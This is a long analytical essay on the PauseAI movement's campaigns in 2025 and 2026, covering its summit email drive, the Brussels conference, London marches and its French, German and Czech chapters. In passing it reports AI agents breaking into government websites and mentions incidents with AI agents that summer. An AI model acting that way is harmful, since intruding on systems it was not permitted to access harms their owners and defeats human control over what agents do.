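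The Paris protest drew fewer than ten protesters and almost as many journalists. A national newspaper wouldn't normally send a reporter to a protest that small, so the protests elsewhere probably made this one worth a story.

Protesting on a shared date did not replace local organizing. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, PauseAI's London protest was smaller than the one before the Seoul summit. Joseph Miller explained in the discussion under his *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that he had been busy and had put far less effort into it. He finds that turnout always depends heavily on how much work goes into organizing.

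### Emails for the summit in India

PauseAI ran a campaign around the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes call it the first campaign that PauseAI coordinated across the whole federation. PauseAI Global launched an international petition, and the movement's website linked to an email tool for each country. Each chapter chose which of its own politicians to contact and looked for people to write to them.

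PauseAI's campaign page *India AI Impact Summit 2026* asked governments for independent safety tests before companies deploy the most powerful systems, international oversight with real powers of enforcement, and binding commitments. It did not ask for a pause. These were realistic requests for a summit where PauseAI feared that safety would drop off the agenda altogether. But PauseAI had no partner to accommodate in this campaign, so softening the demand was its own choice.

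The email tool came from Activoice, a French organization. makesense's *Activoice*, a profile on a jobs site, describes the organization's first product as an AI tool for pressuring companies and local politicians. A campaign organizer enters a goal and a list of people to contact. According to Activoice's *Getting Started*, the platform can match supporters to politicians by location and use AI to write a different message for each recipient. In the India campaign, a supporter picked a country, answered a couple of questions, checked the draft and sent it from their own email address.

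Using AI for this is consistent with PauseAI's position, which would let people keep using existing models. But the emails are meant to show that voters care. A parliamentary assistant who realizes that Activoice chose the recipients and wrote the drafts may treat a thousand different emails much like a thousand copies of one email.

PauseAI also told people whose country wasn't listed that they could join another country's campaign if they spoke the language. This produces more emails, but a French politician has little reason to worry about the views of a Belgian who can't vote in France.

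Activoice lets PauseAI count how many people take part in actions such as writing to politicians. PauseAI's own site has a web app, the *Email Builder*, that helps people write these messages, but PauseAI had no way to track participation in such actions until the India campaign.

### What the India campaign achieved

Da Rui and Fournes report that twelve chapters took part, that representatives in fourteen countries received thousands of emails, and that thousands of people signed the petition. The campaign page does list fourteen countries, but it described the German version of the tool as still under construction.

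Most of the petition's signatures came after 12 February, when PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) announced the first thousand, four days before the summit opened. PauseAI Australia's *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* showed 4,977 in May, and a later copy of the group's petition showed 6,796. The page still invited people to sign after the campaign ended, in support of safety commitments at future summits, so it is unclear how many had signed by the time the delegates met.

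The Australian chapter's own results were much smaller. PauseAI's progress page lists 70 emails to policymakers, including a minister and an assistant minister, and 70 signatures, so the petition counter presumably combines signatures from several countries. PauseAI Australia listed six attendees for its online launch and one for a workshop in Canberra, on the page *India Impact Summit*.

If every country had sent 70 emails, the total would have been 980. For the total to reach even 2,000, the other thirteen countries must have averaged about 150 each, and a few larger chapters probably sent most of those emails. PauseAI had promised to publish how many people took part and how many policymakers they contacted. Da Rui and Fournes give only "thousands" of emails, although they now have a tool that counts them. With exact figures for each country, other chapters could see which methods to copy.

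The campaign also let small chapters do things they couldn't have done alone. An article in a large French weekly had 40 signatories from several countries, including four experts the Australians had found. Da Rui and Fournes call the campaign a successful test of their infrastructure and don't claim that it changed anything at the summit, which seems fair.

### The conference in the European Parliament

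On 23 February, three days after the Indian summit ended, PauseAI closed PauseCon Brussels with a public conference in the European Parliament. The British chapter ran PauseCon for PauseAI Global. Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář co-hosted the conference, and its panellists came from four political families.

Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended, along with aides and journalists. PauseAI already had a connection with at least four of them, or had invited them to speak (Kolář, Benifei, Bricmont and Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament), so only a few can have come just to listen. Still, getting a vice-president and one of the AI Act's two lead negotiators to attend was a good result for an organization with three directors.

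Miller's account of what Benifei proposed differs from da Rui and Fournes's. Miller writes that Benifei thought the AI Act's code of practice could cover models that companies use internally before release, and does not mention conditional restrictions on development. Benifei may well have suggested both, but the restrictions are much closer to a pause, so a recording or transcript would be useful.

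The European Parliament suits an organization like PauseAI because voters in 27 countries elect its members. A German and a Romanian volunteer can lobby the same institution, each as a constituent of some of its members. Miller reports that several people who came to Brussels later met their own MEPs to follow up.

### The jobs campaign and Claude Mythos

By mid-2026 the chapters were running a second joint campaign, called "AI is not just coming for your job". PauseAI uses worries about jobs to start conversations about catastrophic risk with people who have not thought about it. Miller calls job losses a "stepping stone" and says the British chapter presents the risks as points on one spectrum that society moves along as AI becomes more powerful.

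Da Rui and Fournes describe the results of the French chapter, which ran a public survey that Le Monde reported on, published an opinion piece in the magazine Le Nouvel Obs and held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities. Six other organizations joined the campaign, and more than seventy people gave testimonies that the chapter could reuse. The chapter estimates that supporters sent over 1,000 emails through Activoice, far more than came from Australia in the India campaign. Da Rui and Fournes chose France to show what a strong chapter can do, so its results don't show how the campaign went elsewhere.

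Employment is an easy subject to raise with a stranger, but a pause would only partly protect jobs, because companies could go on replacing people with existing models. Someone who joins because they fear for their job might reasonably want retraining or stronger unions first, and PauseAI would need to explain why they should spend their free time on a treaty about training runs.

PauseAI has also built a rapid-response system for major AI news. By mid-2026 it had used the system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. It sent out an explanation, which many volunteers said helped them understand the news and talk about it with people they knew. Miller hopes volunteers would do far more after a serious AI accident, contacting every major British newspaper and protesting wherever the prime minister went until he opened negotiations.

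Protesters took to the streets more quickly that September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported on a gathering outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The gathering seems to be the emergency protest that Laiba Rehman helped arrange.

### The London march of February 2026

On Saturday 28 February, five days after the Brussels conference, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of several AI companies. Their partners included Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise, a youth campaign. Global Action Plan, which was coordinating protests against data centres that weekend, also supported the march. In its invitation, PauseAI called it the first coalition march of AI activist groups.

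The organizers had agreed in advance on one demand, that the chief executives of the leading AI companies say publicly that they supported a pause (PauseAI, 2026, press release). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle, so PauseAI called on the others, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, to do the same. Pull the Plug could accept this demand without endorsing everything in PauseAI's treaty.

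The marchers met outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road, briefly stopped traffic on a main road near King's Cross, and paused for speeches outside Meta and Google DeepMind. According to Transformer, a host called Lydia asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time. Irina Tavera warned about autonomous weapons and argued that countries could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

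People in the crowd had come for many reasons. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag accusing AI of stealing everything. A musician wanted a licensing system that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Many people mentioned data centres' water use. One marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic, but was alarmed by the speed of progress and did not want to promote human extinction.

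The people Transformer's reporter asked at the march had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although it was widely covered that week and the reporter had expected everyone to be talking about it. The march had evidently reached people who do not usually follow news about AI companies, and PauseAI needs to reach more of them.

### Three hundred or five hundred

Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its largest, and PauseAI said more than 300 people marched. Pull the Plug estimated 500 for the whole day, including the assembly afterwards. These figures are compatible if some 200 people left early, arrived late or came only for the assembly. *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer's account for Extinction Rebellion UK, recalls "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong.

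Miller admitted that even the estimate of 300 people was highly uncertain, because the crowd was moving and nobody could see all of it at once. He thought it was reasonably conservative, given that Pull the Plug's estimate was higher.

It is harder to say how many of the marchers were PauseAI's. Miller had written that the two main groups brought equal numbers. Michaël Trazzi, the filmmaker who founded Stop the AI Race, concluded that only about 150 people had marched specifically for a pause. He pointed out that PauseAI's sign-up page had 227 names, and that the turnout of 300 exceeded that only because Pull the Plug had used a separate form. Miller thought 150 was a bit low because many people supported both groups and more had signed up through PauseAI.

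Either way, Pull the Plug, which campaigns about current harms, brought roughly as many people as PauseAI, though it had existed for only a few months and PauseAI for almost three years. This casts some doubt on Miller's view that a focus on future AI lets PauseAI grow faster than groups that campaign about existing harms, although two groups at one march are a small sample.

### Did the assembly agree on a pause?

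After the march, people gathered in a church in Queen Square for food and an assembly. The sign-up form, *March Against The Machines*, had advertised a discussion of what people wanted a world with AI to look like. Da Rui and Fournes write that participants who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". If so, this would be good evidence that people with other worries can be persuaded to support PauseAI's demand.

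A technical AI safety researcher who took part disputed this in the discussion under their essay. About eight people sat at each table and told one another their concerns about AI. One person per table then summarized the conversation, usually as a list of concerns, and at the end somebody combined these into a longer list. The researcher saw no convergence and did not think anyone had changed their mind. Existential risk appeared on several lists, including the final one, but people who already believed in it had brought it up.

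The researcher's account is more convincing because it explains how the discussion worked, and listing concerns would not normally produce a shared demand. The organizers had also made the pause the official demand before anyone arrived. During the march, Fournes had already told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that people with many different concerns had all decided that AI should slow down.

The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's account may explain the disagreement. She wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause, by which she meant one long enough for people to decide together what to build. She worried about nature, creativity, jobs and who controls the technology. She could sincerely have told PauseAI that she wanted a pause without meaning a treaty that stops training until developers can guarantee safety. If several people at the assembly spoke like her, da Rui and Fournes could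 have taken their words as agreement even though the researcher did not.

### What the partners cost and brought

The same researcher's more serious complaint was that a PauseAI representative gave a speech without mentioning existential risk, the main reason for PauseAI's own demand. The researcher had noticed the same omission in the British chapter's campaigns to contact members of Parliament. The researcher did like the idea of marching with other groups and accepted that some of the speeches would be bad.

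Transformer reports that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk. Both accounts can be true, because PauseAI had more than one speaker. The press release also quoted Stuart Russell on the danger of human extinction. Still, someone who heard only one of PauseAI's speeches could have left without learning what made it different from the other groups.

In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, another participant complained of too much "doomer" rhetoric from the organizers and speakers, whose talk of transformative technology sounded like advertising for AI. The writer thought such rhetoric was the worst possible basis for a popular front. A coalition can disappoint people on both sides. If PauseAI had talked about extinction at every stop, it might have lost some of the people who doubled the size of the march.

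In return, the partners helped PauseAI get news coverage. The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the march, and da Rui and Fournes list several international newspapers that used pictures of its placards to illustrate stories about public concern. These pictures will reach many readers who would never attend a meeting. But those readers won't learn from a placard that the pause it demands refers to frontier training, and they may take it as a protest against AI in general. Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI should keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling, which is difficult on a march where some people want most uses of AI to end.

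Miller recognizes the temptation to water down the message, but argues that PauseAI's name commits it to a strong position whatever its partners want. The name helps somewhat, because a partner has to print the word "pause" on its leaflets. But people can repeat the word and give it another meaning, as in the Extinction Rebellion volunteer's article.

A narrow demand can also bring people in. The writer Robin Sloan joined a Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in July 2026 because he admired its one precise request, that every major AI company's chief executive commit to a pause if all the others credibly did the same. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. Trazzi's marches still attract a mixed crowd. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the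 participants come from groups such as those opposing data centres. Different groups can evidently march behind a specific demand, as long as the speakers explain it.

Some subjects may suit both sides better than others. Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. They are a present concern, and they also lead fairly naturally to the question of whether people can keep control. PauseAI UK has also started a campaign for a British law on AI companies' liability and is looking for other organizations to support it. Artists and people worried about extinction could both want that law for their own reasons, without pretending to agree on other issues.

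The best measure of the February coalition would be how many people who came through Pull the Plug later did something for PauseAI. The chapter could have collected marchers' email addresses and checked six months later who had come to a meeting or written to a politician. The partners clearly made the march bigger and got it noticed, but without such figures it is unclear whether they made PauseAI's own constituency much larger.

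### Paris and San Francisco, November 2026

Stop the AI Race became an important partner later in the year. On 17 September it led dozens of protesters to San Francisco's city hall, starting at OpenAI's headquarters and stopping at Anthropic's offices. Africanews' *À San Francisco, des manifestants réclament une pause dans la course* (2026) reported that they asked the city to declare a state of emergency over AI, urged the companies' employees to resign, and called for a pause and a global treaty.

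On 14 November, five days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Stop the AI Race organized protests in about twenty cities. One was the French chapter's march from the American embassy to the Chinese one, which set off from near the Place de la Concorde and was due to finish at the Trocadéro. Clubic reported beforehand that volunteers in Marseille would also hand out leaflets outside the American consulate.

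About a hundred people marched in Paris, according to Clémence Peyrot, the French chapter's executive director. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, a report from the news agency AFP, gives her estimate and puts the crowd in San Francisco at about 150. The Paris turnout was at least ten times that of May 2024, though small for a city with so many demonstrations. The chapter has about the same number of paying members. People also protested in Montreal, Berlin and Washington, where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, took part.

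In May 2024, PauseAI called the protests and supplied the demands for every city. In November 2026, another organization coordinated protests in about twice as many cities, and PauseAI's French chapter ran one of the marches. This arrangement makes sense for PauseAI, which has no chapter in the United States and has fallen out with PauseAI US, but it gave PauseAI less control over the message. In San Francisco, the protesters wanted a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that surpasses human mental abilities. The French chapter wanted a pause on developing the most advanced systems until someone could guarantee their safety, which would apply much sooner than a ban on superintelligence. The difference mattered little that day because both groups wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty.

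### London without Pull the Plug

PauseAI UK organized its own march in London in November. Yeni Şafak, using a report from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, wrote that hundreds of people took part. All three marchers it quoted talked about human extinction, and two explicitly called for a halt. Three people chosen by a reporter may not represent the whole march, but their message was much closer to PauseAI's than most of what people had said in February.

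Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*, relying on the Russian state news agency TASS, gave a much higher estimate of about 1,000 people, most of them young, at a rally for a pause outside Downing Street. One protester, like Meindertsma before him, cited the agreement to protect the ozone layer as a precedent. The report does not name an organizer, but it may describe the end of PauseAI UK's march, in which case "hundreds" and "about 1,000" are two estimates of the same crowd.

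After the February march, Miller hoped to hold another at least twice as large, or about 600 people. If TASS was describing the same event and counted accurately, the new march comfortably passed that, but "hundreds" could mean anything from 200 upwards. Even a repeat of February's 300 would be progress, because PauseAI UK was the only organizer Anadolu named this time, so the chapter might no longer need a partner to draw a crowd that size. The summer's incidents with AI agents and Coxon's resignation probably raised turnout as much as anything the organizers did.

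Pull the Plug scheduled its own national march for 5 December, reusing the name of the February march, March Against the Machines. Its page *Let People Control AI* also announced an assembly after the march to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people choose to walk with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. The page lists surveillance, misinformation, copyright and environmental damage among its concerns, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. Pull the Plug invited anyone concerned about AI, so PauseAI's supporters would be welcome, but they would be marching for regulation in general.

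## Organizing outside the English-speaking world

PauseAI's most developed chapters outside English-speaking countries are in France and Germany. The French chapter has become known through campaigns and public events, while the German chapter has so far had more success reaching politicians and professors than drawing crowds. The other chapters in continental Europe are small and mostly new. There is little public evidence of activity in Africa or Latin America, and in mid-2026 PauseAI had no organized presence in Asia.

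### France: from a metro exit to the G7

The French chapter first gathered in May 2024, outside a metro station in the 7th arrondissement of Paris. Salim Boujaddi, an 18-year-old mathematics student, held a sign saying that nobody would board a plane with a 14% risk of an accident. Three first-year students from the engineering school Télécom Paris had brought placards but hadn't decided what to write on them. Gilles Bréda, a 28-year-old professional musician who had helped start the chapter, was at his first demonstration. He told La Tribune that he supported safe AI and wasn't against the technology itself.

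Maxime Fournes, the chapter's founder, blamed the state of the French debate, saying that total ignorance of the subject was leading the country's leaders to make terrible decisions. He cited a report in which a government committee had just advised President Emmanuel Macron to massively accelerate investment in AI. Fournes objected that the committee had ignored how fast the technology was changing, particularly the development of autonomous agents, which give themselves instructions to carry out complex tasks. Agents could do very little in May 2024, but two years later OpenAI's agents were breaking into government websites. That supports this part of his criticism, although it doesn't settle how much France should have invested.

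The chapter's well-known opponents included Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta. He sat on that committee and rejected the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence. La Tribune wrote that French laboratories seemed to share his optimism, and Bréda complained that nobody in the country was offering an alternative. Another opponent, Margaret Mitchell, head of ethics at the Franco-American company Hugging Face, argued that too much attention to distant risks makes people overlook what AI is doing now, such as amplifying discrimination. The protesters disagreed with each other about this. One of the Télécom students said AI would worsen every problem society already had, while Bréda thought discrimination less catastrophic than an imminent cyberattack or bioterrorism.

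The newspaper also noticed that the protesters used the vocabulary of effective altruism, which it described as a controversial ideology popular in Silicon Valley and Oxford. Fournes replied that his movement had no direct links with it. That may have been true of the French chapter, but PauseAI as a whole had recruited heavily among effective altruists the year before. Keeping a distance made sense in Paris, where the connection would have attracted few volunteers and made it easy for critics to dismiss the other volunteers.

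To change how the French public talks about AI, the chapter planned a conference before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. This was probably what da Rui and Fournes call the largest French-speaking AI safety conference to date. In a document for potential partners, Pause IA said it expected more than 200 participants and at least ten partner organizations, and wanted the event to produce concrete proposals for the summit. Partners could run a stand, present a scientific poster or sit on the jury of a competition. The format was a clever choice because a civil servant or researcher who would never join a protest can attend a conference without supporting a pause. Da Rui and Fournes don't give the attendance, so it is unclear whether the chapter reached its target.

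Pause IA is a nonprofit association with a Paris address, according to makesense's *Pause IA*, and it has its own board. In 2025 PauseAI advertised for a paid director to work there, on a twelve-month contract at €45,000 to €60,000. PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)* told applicants to refine the volunteers' existing strategy rather than create a new one. The director would coordinate with the French board but report to PauseAI Global's organizing director. If the two had wanted different things, the director would have had to disappoint one of them. For example, the board might have wanted to spend the winter on French elections while Global wanted everyone to work on its campaign for the Indian summit.

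By June 2026 PauseAI's French chapter had an executive director, Clémence Peyrot, and paid its own staff, which should give the French board more say. It had also opened ten local groups since December.

The chapter collected AI safety pledges from candidates in the March 2026 municipal elections, and the national press covered the campaign. Mayors have no power over what OpenAI trains, but French municipal politics has unusual links to national politics. Municipal councils supply about 95% of the electors who choose the Senate, and half of the Senate was due for election that September. Presidential candidates also need signatures from 500 elected officials, most of whom are mayors in practice, and the next presidential election is in 2027. A small local group can also easily get a meeting with a candidate for mayor. Da Rui and Fournes don't say how many candidates signed or what they promised,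 so it is hard to tell whether the chapter gained useful allies or only general statements of support for AI safety.

The French chapter ran its own campaign around the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June and turned its materials into a kit for other chapters. Among the other six G7 countries, Britain, Canada and Germany had chapters with named leaders, which could have used the kit. Italy and Japan had no such chapters, and PauseAI US works separately.

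The chapter at first found the summit's official statements on AI safety very disappointing. It responded more positively after a meeting on 17 June between the governments and the heads of American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ChannelNews, citing Politico, reported that Macron had announced a platform on which "some democracies" would discuss the risks of AI and define common standards. Pause IA welcomed this as a sign that the G7 now recognized major security risks, and asked France, which holds the group's presidency until the end of 2026, to do everything it could to put the cooperation into practice.

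The chapter had some reason to be pleased, since seven governments can probably agree on safety tests faster than 193 can. But a platform for democracies leaves out China, and PauseAI's treaty would need China's signature. Pause IA itself argued that safety has to be a common good for the whole world because the risks don't stop at borders. If Chinese officials see AI safety as a G7 project, it will be harder to persuade them that a pause isn't meant to hold them back. There is no evidence that the chapter's campaign influenced the announcement. In January the chapter will lose its best argument for why France in particular should act, because the presidency passes to the United States, whose president opposes international regulation of AI.

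### Germany: forty politicians and twenty protesters

In May 2024 PauseAI had groups in Berlin, Oldenburg and Augsburg, according to *Diese Bewegung möchte KI-Entwicklungen stoppen*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n. The article described the movement as having little momentum. Two years later the German chapter had briefed more than 40 of the 630 members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Da Rui and Fournes don't report what any of them did afterwards.

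The chapter came up with its own statement asking the government to support red lines for AI. The signatures of 152 professors gave it some respectability, and the newsletter of the weekly Die Zeit and several national radio programmes mentioned it. Professors are useful allies for a small group because politicians can't easily dismiss them as professional activists, though a politician might still ask how many of them work on AI. One speaker the chapter announced for a rally in Munich, Tim Schrabback, is an astrophysicist at the University of Innsbruck. He can explain why an educated person might worry about AI, but he is not an authority on whether engineers can control a language model.

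The chapter has found it much harder to get people onto the street. On the second weekend of September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, and PauseAI held a rally at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. The timing was about as good as PauseAI could have hoped for, but Berliner Abendblatt's *Demonstration für KI-Regulierung*, a dpa news agency report, counted only about 20 people. Berliner Zeitung's *Das könnte das Ende der Menschheit sein* later put the number at about 30.

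Few people came to the Brandenburg Gate, though Germans turn out in large numbers for other causes. Fridays for Future, the school climate movement, claimed 1.4 million participants across the country on a single day in September 2019. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt*, which examines why so few people protest about AI, describes how Benjamin Schmidt, the chapter's co-leader, became an activist. His story may partly explain the low turnout.

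As a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, Schmidt thought that a machine could surpass people, but not for at least 50 years. He assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, other people would take care of it. After the release of ChatGPT and later AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, he thought the danger was close. He was surprised that so few people seemed interested in where AI was leading. He gave up his doctorate in bioinformatics and went to work for PauseAI full time.

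Few people have an experience like that at work, and most can go on believing what Schmidt used to believe. The hardest belief for PauseAI to change is probably that somebody else will take care of the problem, because even people who are very frightened of AI can believe that. The chief executives' warnings may even have strengthened this belief by giving the impression that the people in charge were now dealing with the problem.

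Many Germans also suspect that the warnings are advertising. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* ("Mistaking a warning for advertising"), traces this view to a 2023 comment on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, which called the hype about AI the best marketing technology companies could wish for. On this view, anyone who warns about superhuman AI raises the share price of the companies that claim to be building it. Fersen thinks this confuses warnings with advertising, because companies sell superintelligence as a product but fight the warnings about it. As an example of the selling, he cites Mark Zuckerberg's promise of a personal superintelligence for everybody. His argument would have been stronger before September 2026, when several chief executives issued such a warning themselves.

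Theresa Züger, who studies AI and society at a Berlin research institute, was sceptical of the chief executives for another reason. In *Das Hauptproblem ist die Verantwortungslosigkeit*, an interview with the left-leaning daily taz, she said the main problem was irresponsibility, not speed. She argued that when people hear that AI is racing ahead or threatening humanity, they start to see it as a force of nature and feel powerless, even though every harm results from someone's decision to allow it. That could explain why some people who fear AI don't protest, but she has no evidence that it does, and PauseAI tells its supporters that they can do something about the danger. She also said that more oversight and international agreements were broadly the right direction, so PauseAI shouldn't write off critics like her.

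Schmidt's message at the rally suited such an audience well. He said that only elected governments, not a few private companies, should decide about risks like these. Someone who distrusts Sam Altman can agree with this whether or not Altman's warnings are sincere.

Germans who worry about AI can also protest with Fairness jetzt ("fairness now"), an initiative that demonstrated outside the Chancellery in Berlin in February 2026. In *Was macht KI-Systeme zur Gefahr für uns?*, a representative spoke to Düperthal about lost jobs, chatbots that make children dependent on them, surveillance software and the power of a few American billionaires. The group had written to Chancellor Friedrich Merz to propose a citizens' assembly on AI, with members statistically representative of the population, and was already in contact with established digital-rights organizations. PauseAI Germany could march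 with a group like this, as the British chapter did with Pull the Plug, but it would have to work with many of the people most likely to regard talk of extinction as marketing.

In early November, about 90 people came to the chapter's rally at the Brandenburg Gate, by its own count. That is three or four times the September figure, though the earlier numbers came from reporters. The Munich rally was scheduled for 28 November at the Viktualienmarkt, the city's central food market, with the chapter's other co-leader, Markus Weiss.

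The German chapter's legal form is unclear. Berliner Zeitung calls it a Verein, the usual German association, which may or may not be officially registered. Other reports use the looser terms "initiative" and "citizens' initiative". The chapter has to do a lot with few people. During the newspaper interview, Schmidt set a team of AI agents to work on a database of all the journalists in Berlin. This didn't break any PauseAI rule, but he had no influence over how far the agents would go, and the newspaper pointed out that he warns about exactly this.

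### Prague and the smaller European chapters

PauseAI's first larger demonstration in Prague was a disappointment. Students held the event, called "Monday for Future", on Jan Palach Square on Monday, 31 August 2026. They had written on social media that at least 500 people should come, but the Czech technology journalist Sedlák, in *Musíme omezit nové algoritmy, výrobu čipů a regulovat výpočetní výkon*, estimated that a few dozen at most did. An earlier event had drawn eight. Supporters from Brno, the second-largest Czech city, were stuck on a train for 110 minutes. After about an hour of speeches, the demonstrators set off towards the government's offices.

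Sedlák thought the speakers had prepared badly or not at all, and he saw annoyed listeners leave. He gave the demonstration almost no chance of reaching its goals. He also pointed out that Czechs rarely protest over digital technology. The exceptions were protests against a telephone monopoly in the early years of the Czech internet and against copyright laws after 2010. Most people now worry more about the cost of housing.

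A few dozen people was a respectable turnout for a young group, but it looked small because the figure of 500 had been mentioned. Better speakers would also have helped, and finding them is easier than overcoming the public's lack of interest. The headline of Sedlák's article, which means "We must limit new algorithms and chip production, and regulate computing power", is a separate problem. PauseAI lists limits on algorithms and chips among its long-term ideas, but the article presented them before the pause itself. Readers who first learn about PauseAI this way will probably find it more radical than those who first hear about a treaty.

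Earlier that year PauseAI had persuaded a Czech member of the European Parliament to co-host its Brussels conference. Interesting a politician had proved easier than drawing a crowd, as it had in Germany.

Information about the other European countries is thin. PauseAI's presence in the smaller ones looks roughly like this:

| Country | Organization | Known activity |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | PauseAI Global's registered foundation; unclear whether there is also an active Dutch chapter | Protests in The Hague in 2023 and 2024 |
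| Czechia | One of two new nonprofits concerned with AI risk | Events in early 2026; the Prague demonstration |
| Belgium | Chapter founded after PauseCon in early 2026; legal form unclear | None widely reported |
| Romania | Chapter with a named leader; legal form unclear | First or second sizeable initiative by mid-2026 |
| Spain | Chapter with a leader; legal form unclear | First or second sizeable initiative by mid-2026 |
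| Italy | No named chapter leader in January 2026 | A protest in Rome in May 2024 |

PauseAI also named leaders for Sweden and Serbia in January 2026.

Most surprisingly, PauseAI named no Dutch chapter leader in January 2026, even though it was founded in the Netherlands, which is also home to the chipmaking-equipment company ASML. The people who might have built a Dutch chapter may have been busy running the international organization. If there is no active chapter, PauseAI is neglecting one of the few small countries whose government could directly affect frontier training.

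Belgian volunteers have a similar advantage because the European Parliament and the Commission are in Brussels. They can attend a hearing without paying for a train or a hotel. They can also reuse what Pause IA has written in French, and Fournes already has some audience in the country. Gresea's *Décoder l'IA, reprendre le contrôle*, an issue of a Belgian economics review, includes an interview with him alongside articles on AI and capitalism. The interview's title translates as "Neither anti-tech nor techno-optimist", which is a sensible way for him to introduce himself to readers who may be more critical of technology companies than he is.

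The Romanian chapter has an obvious person to approach in Victor Negrescu, the Romanian vice-president of the European Parliament who came to PauseAI's conference. Italians have no chapter to join, but Italian television covered a march in London. In *Londra, in piazza contro l'intelligenza artificiale*, Guglielmi described Pause AI as a fast-growing movement worried about jobs, deepfakes, the unauthorized use of creative work and data centres' energy use. She did not mention extinction or a treaty.

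### Language, national politics and the AI Act

The English name causes some trouble. The French chapter translated it, because the French for AI is IA. The German chapter kept "PauseAI", although Germans say KI, so Sonntagsblatt's *Kundgebung fordert Pause bei Entwicklung von KI* had to explain to its readers what AI stands for. "Monday for Future" and "Stop the AI Race" are English too. An English name connects a rally in Berlin with others abroad, but it also makes the movement look foreign, which is a disadvantage in countries where people already suspect that the subject comes from Silicon Valley.

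Schmidt has found a better way to explain the danger to Germans. He compares AI to Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which many of them read at school. An apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't make it stop. The broom keeps following its instruction without any malice, so the poem conveys the problem of controlling AI more accurately than most stories about robots. The comparison fails at the end of the poem, when the old sorcerer comes home and puts everything right.

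Both large chapters call on their own government to lead. In Berlin, PauseAI asks the federal government to press urgently for a treaty that includes the United States and China. In Paris, Peyrot says France should be a driving force in the negotiations, according to Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*. These requests give specific politicians something to act on, which a demand addressed to the whole world would not. Peyrot told AFP, in a report published by La Nación, that only states could end the race and that people could not trust companies to guarantee their safety. Schmidt said something similar in Berlin. This argument probably appeals more to people in countries where the state is expected to regulate business than it would in much of the United States.

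French politicians have a domestic reason to hesitate about a treaty. The government has promoted Mistral, a French company that trains its own language models, as Europe's answer to OpenAI, and a pause would also prevent Mistral from training models above the treaty's limit. Pause IA can reply that a treaty would stop Mistral's much larger American rivals first, but that may not do much to reassure a minister who has championed Mistral.

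PauseAI's volunteers in EU countries can also expect to hear that Europe has already regulated AI. In May 2024 Fournes called the AI Act encouraging but insufficient. This is fair from PauseAI's point of view, because a company in California can train a far more powerful model without the EU's permission, as long as it meets the Act's requirements when it sells the model in Europe.

The Act still makes some of the work easier. Officials in Brussels now have a legal definition of a very large model, and members of parliament know that such models exist. PauseAI can ask for something specific. Miller says Benifei suggested stricter rules for models that companies use internally before release, for example. The danger is that PauseAI ends up campaigning for a stronger AI Act instead of a treaty. A stronger Act would be worth having, but it would bind companies only as far as they want to do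 business in Europe.

The demand also tends to change as it passes from a chapter to a news agency and then to a newspaper. In September, Berliner Abendblatt reported that PauseAI wanted a pause on systems that nobody had shown to be safely controllable. In November, Sonntagsblatt quoted the German chapter as wanting a pause on the most powerful systems until there was a broad consensus that both safety and democratic control were assured. A company with a convincing technical proof could start training again under the first version, but under the second it would also need wide agreement, which could take many more years. The same Sonntagsblatt report said that the movement's aim was a treaty pausing the development of "superintelligence", a much narrower demand. German readers could easily get three different ideas of what PauseAI wants. The British chapter has the same difficulty, but PauseAI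 Global's small communications team is less likely to notice a shift in meaning in a German or Czech newspaper.

The movement also runs its international work in English, so PauseAI required the French director to speak it fluently. The requirement is hard to avoid in a federation of more than fifteen countries, but it narrows the choice of leaders. A trade unionist in Marseille who speaks only French could run an excellent local group and might be better than an engineer at recruiting people unlike the founders. The same person would find it harder to lead the national chapter or to learn much at a PauseCon in London.

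### Africa and Latin America

PauseAI named chapter leaders for Kenya and Nigeria in January 2026. It isn't clear how many volunteers the chapters have, whether either is registered, or what they have done. Da Rui and Fournes mention neither country in their long account of the movement. English is an official language in both countries, so volunteers there can use PauseAI's guides and leaflets without translating them.

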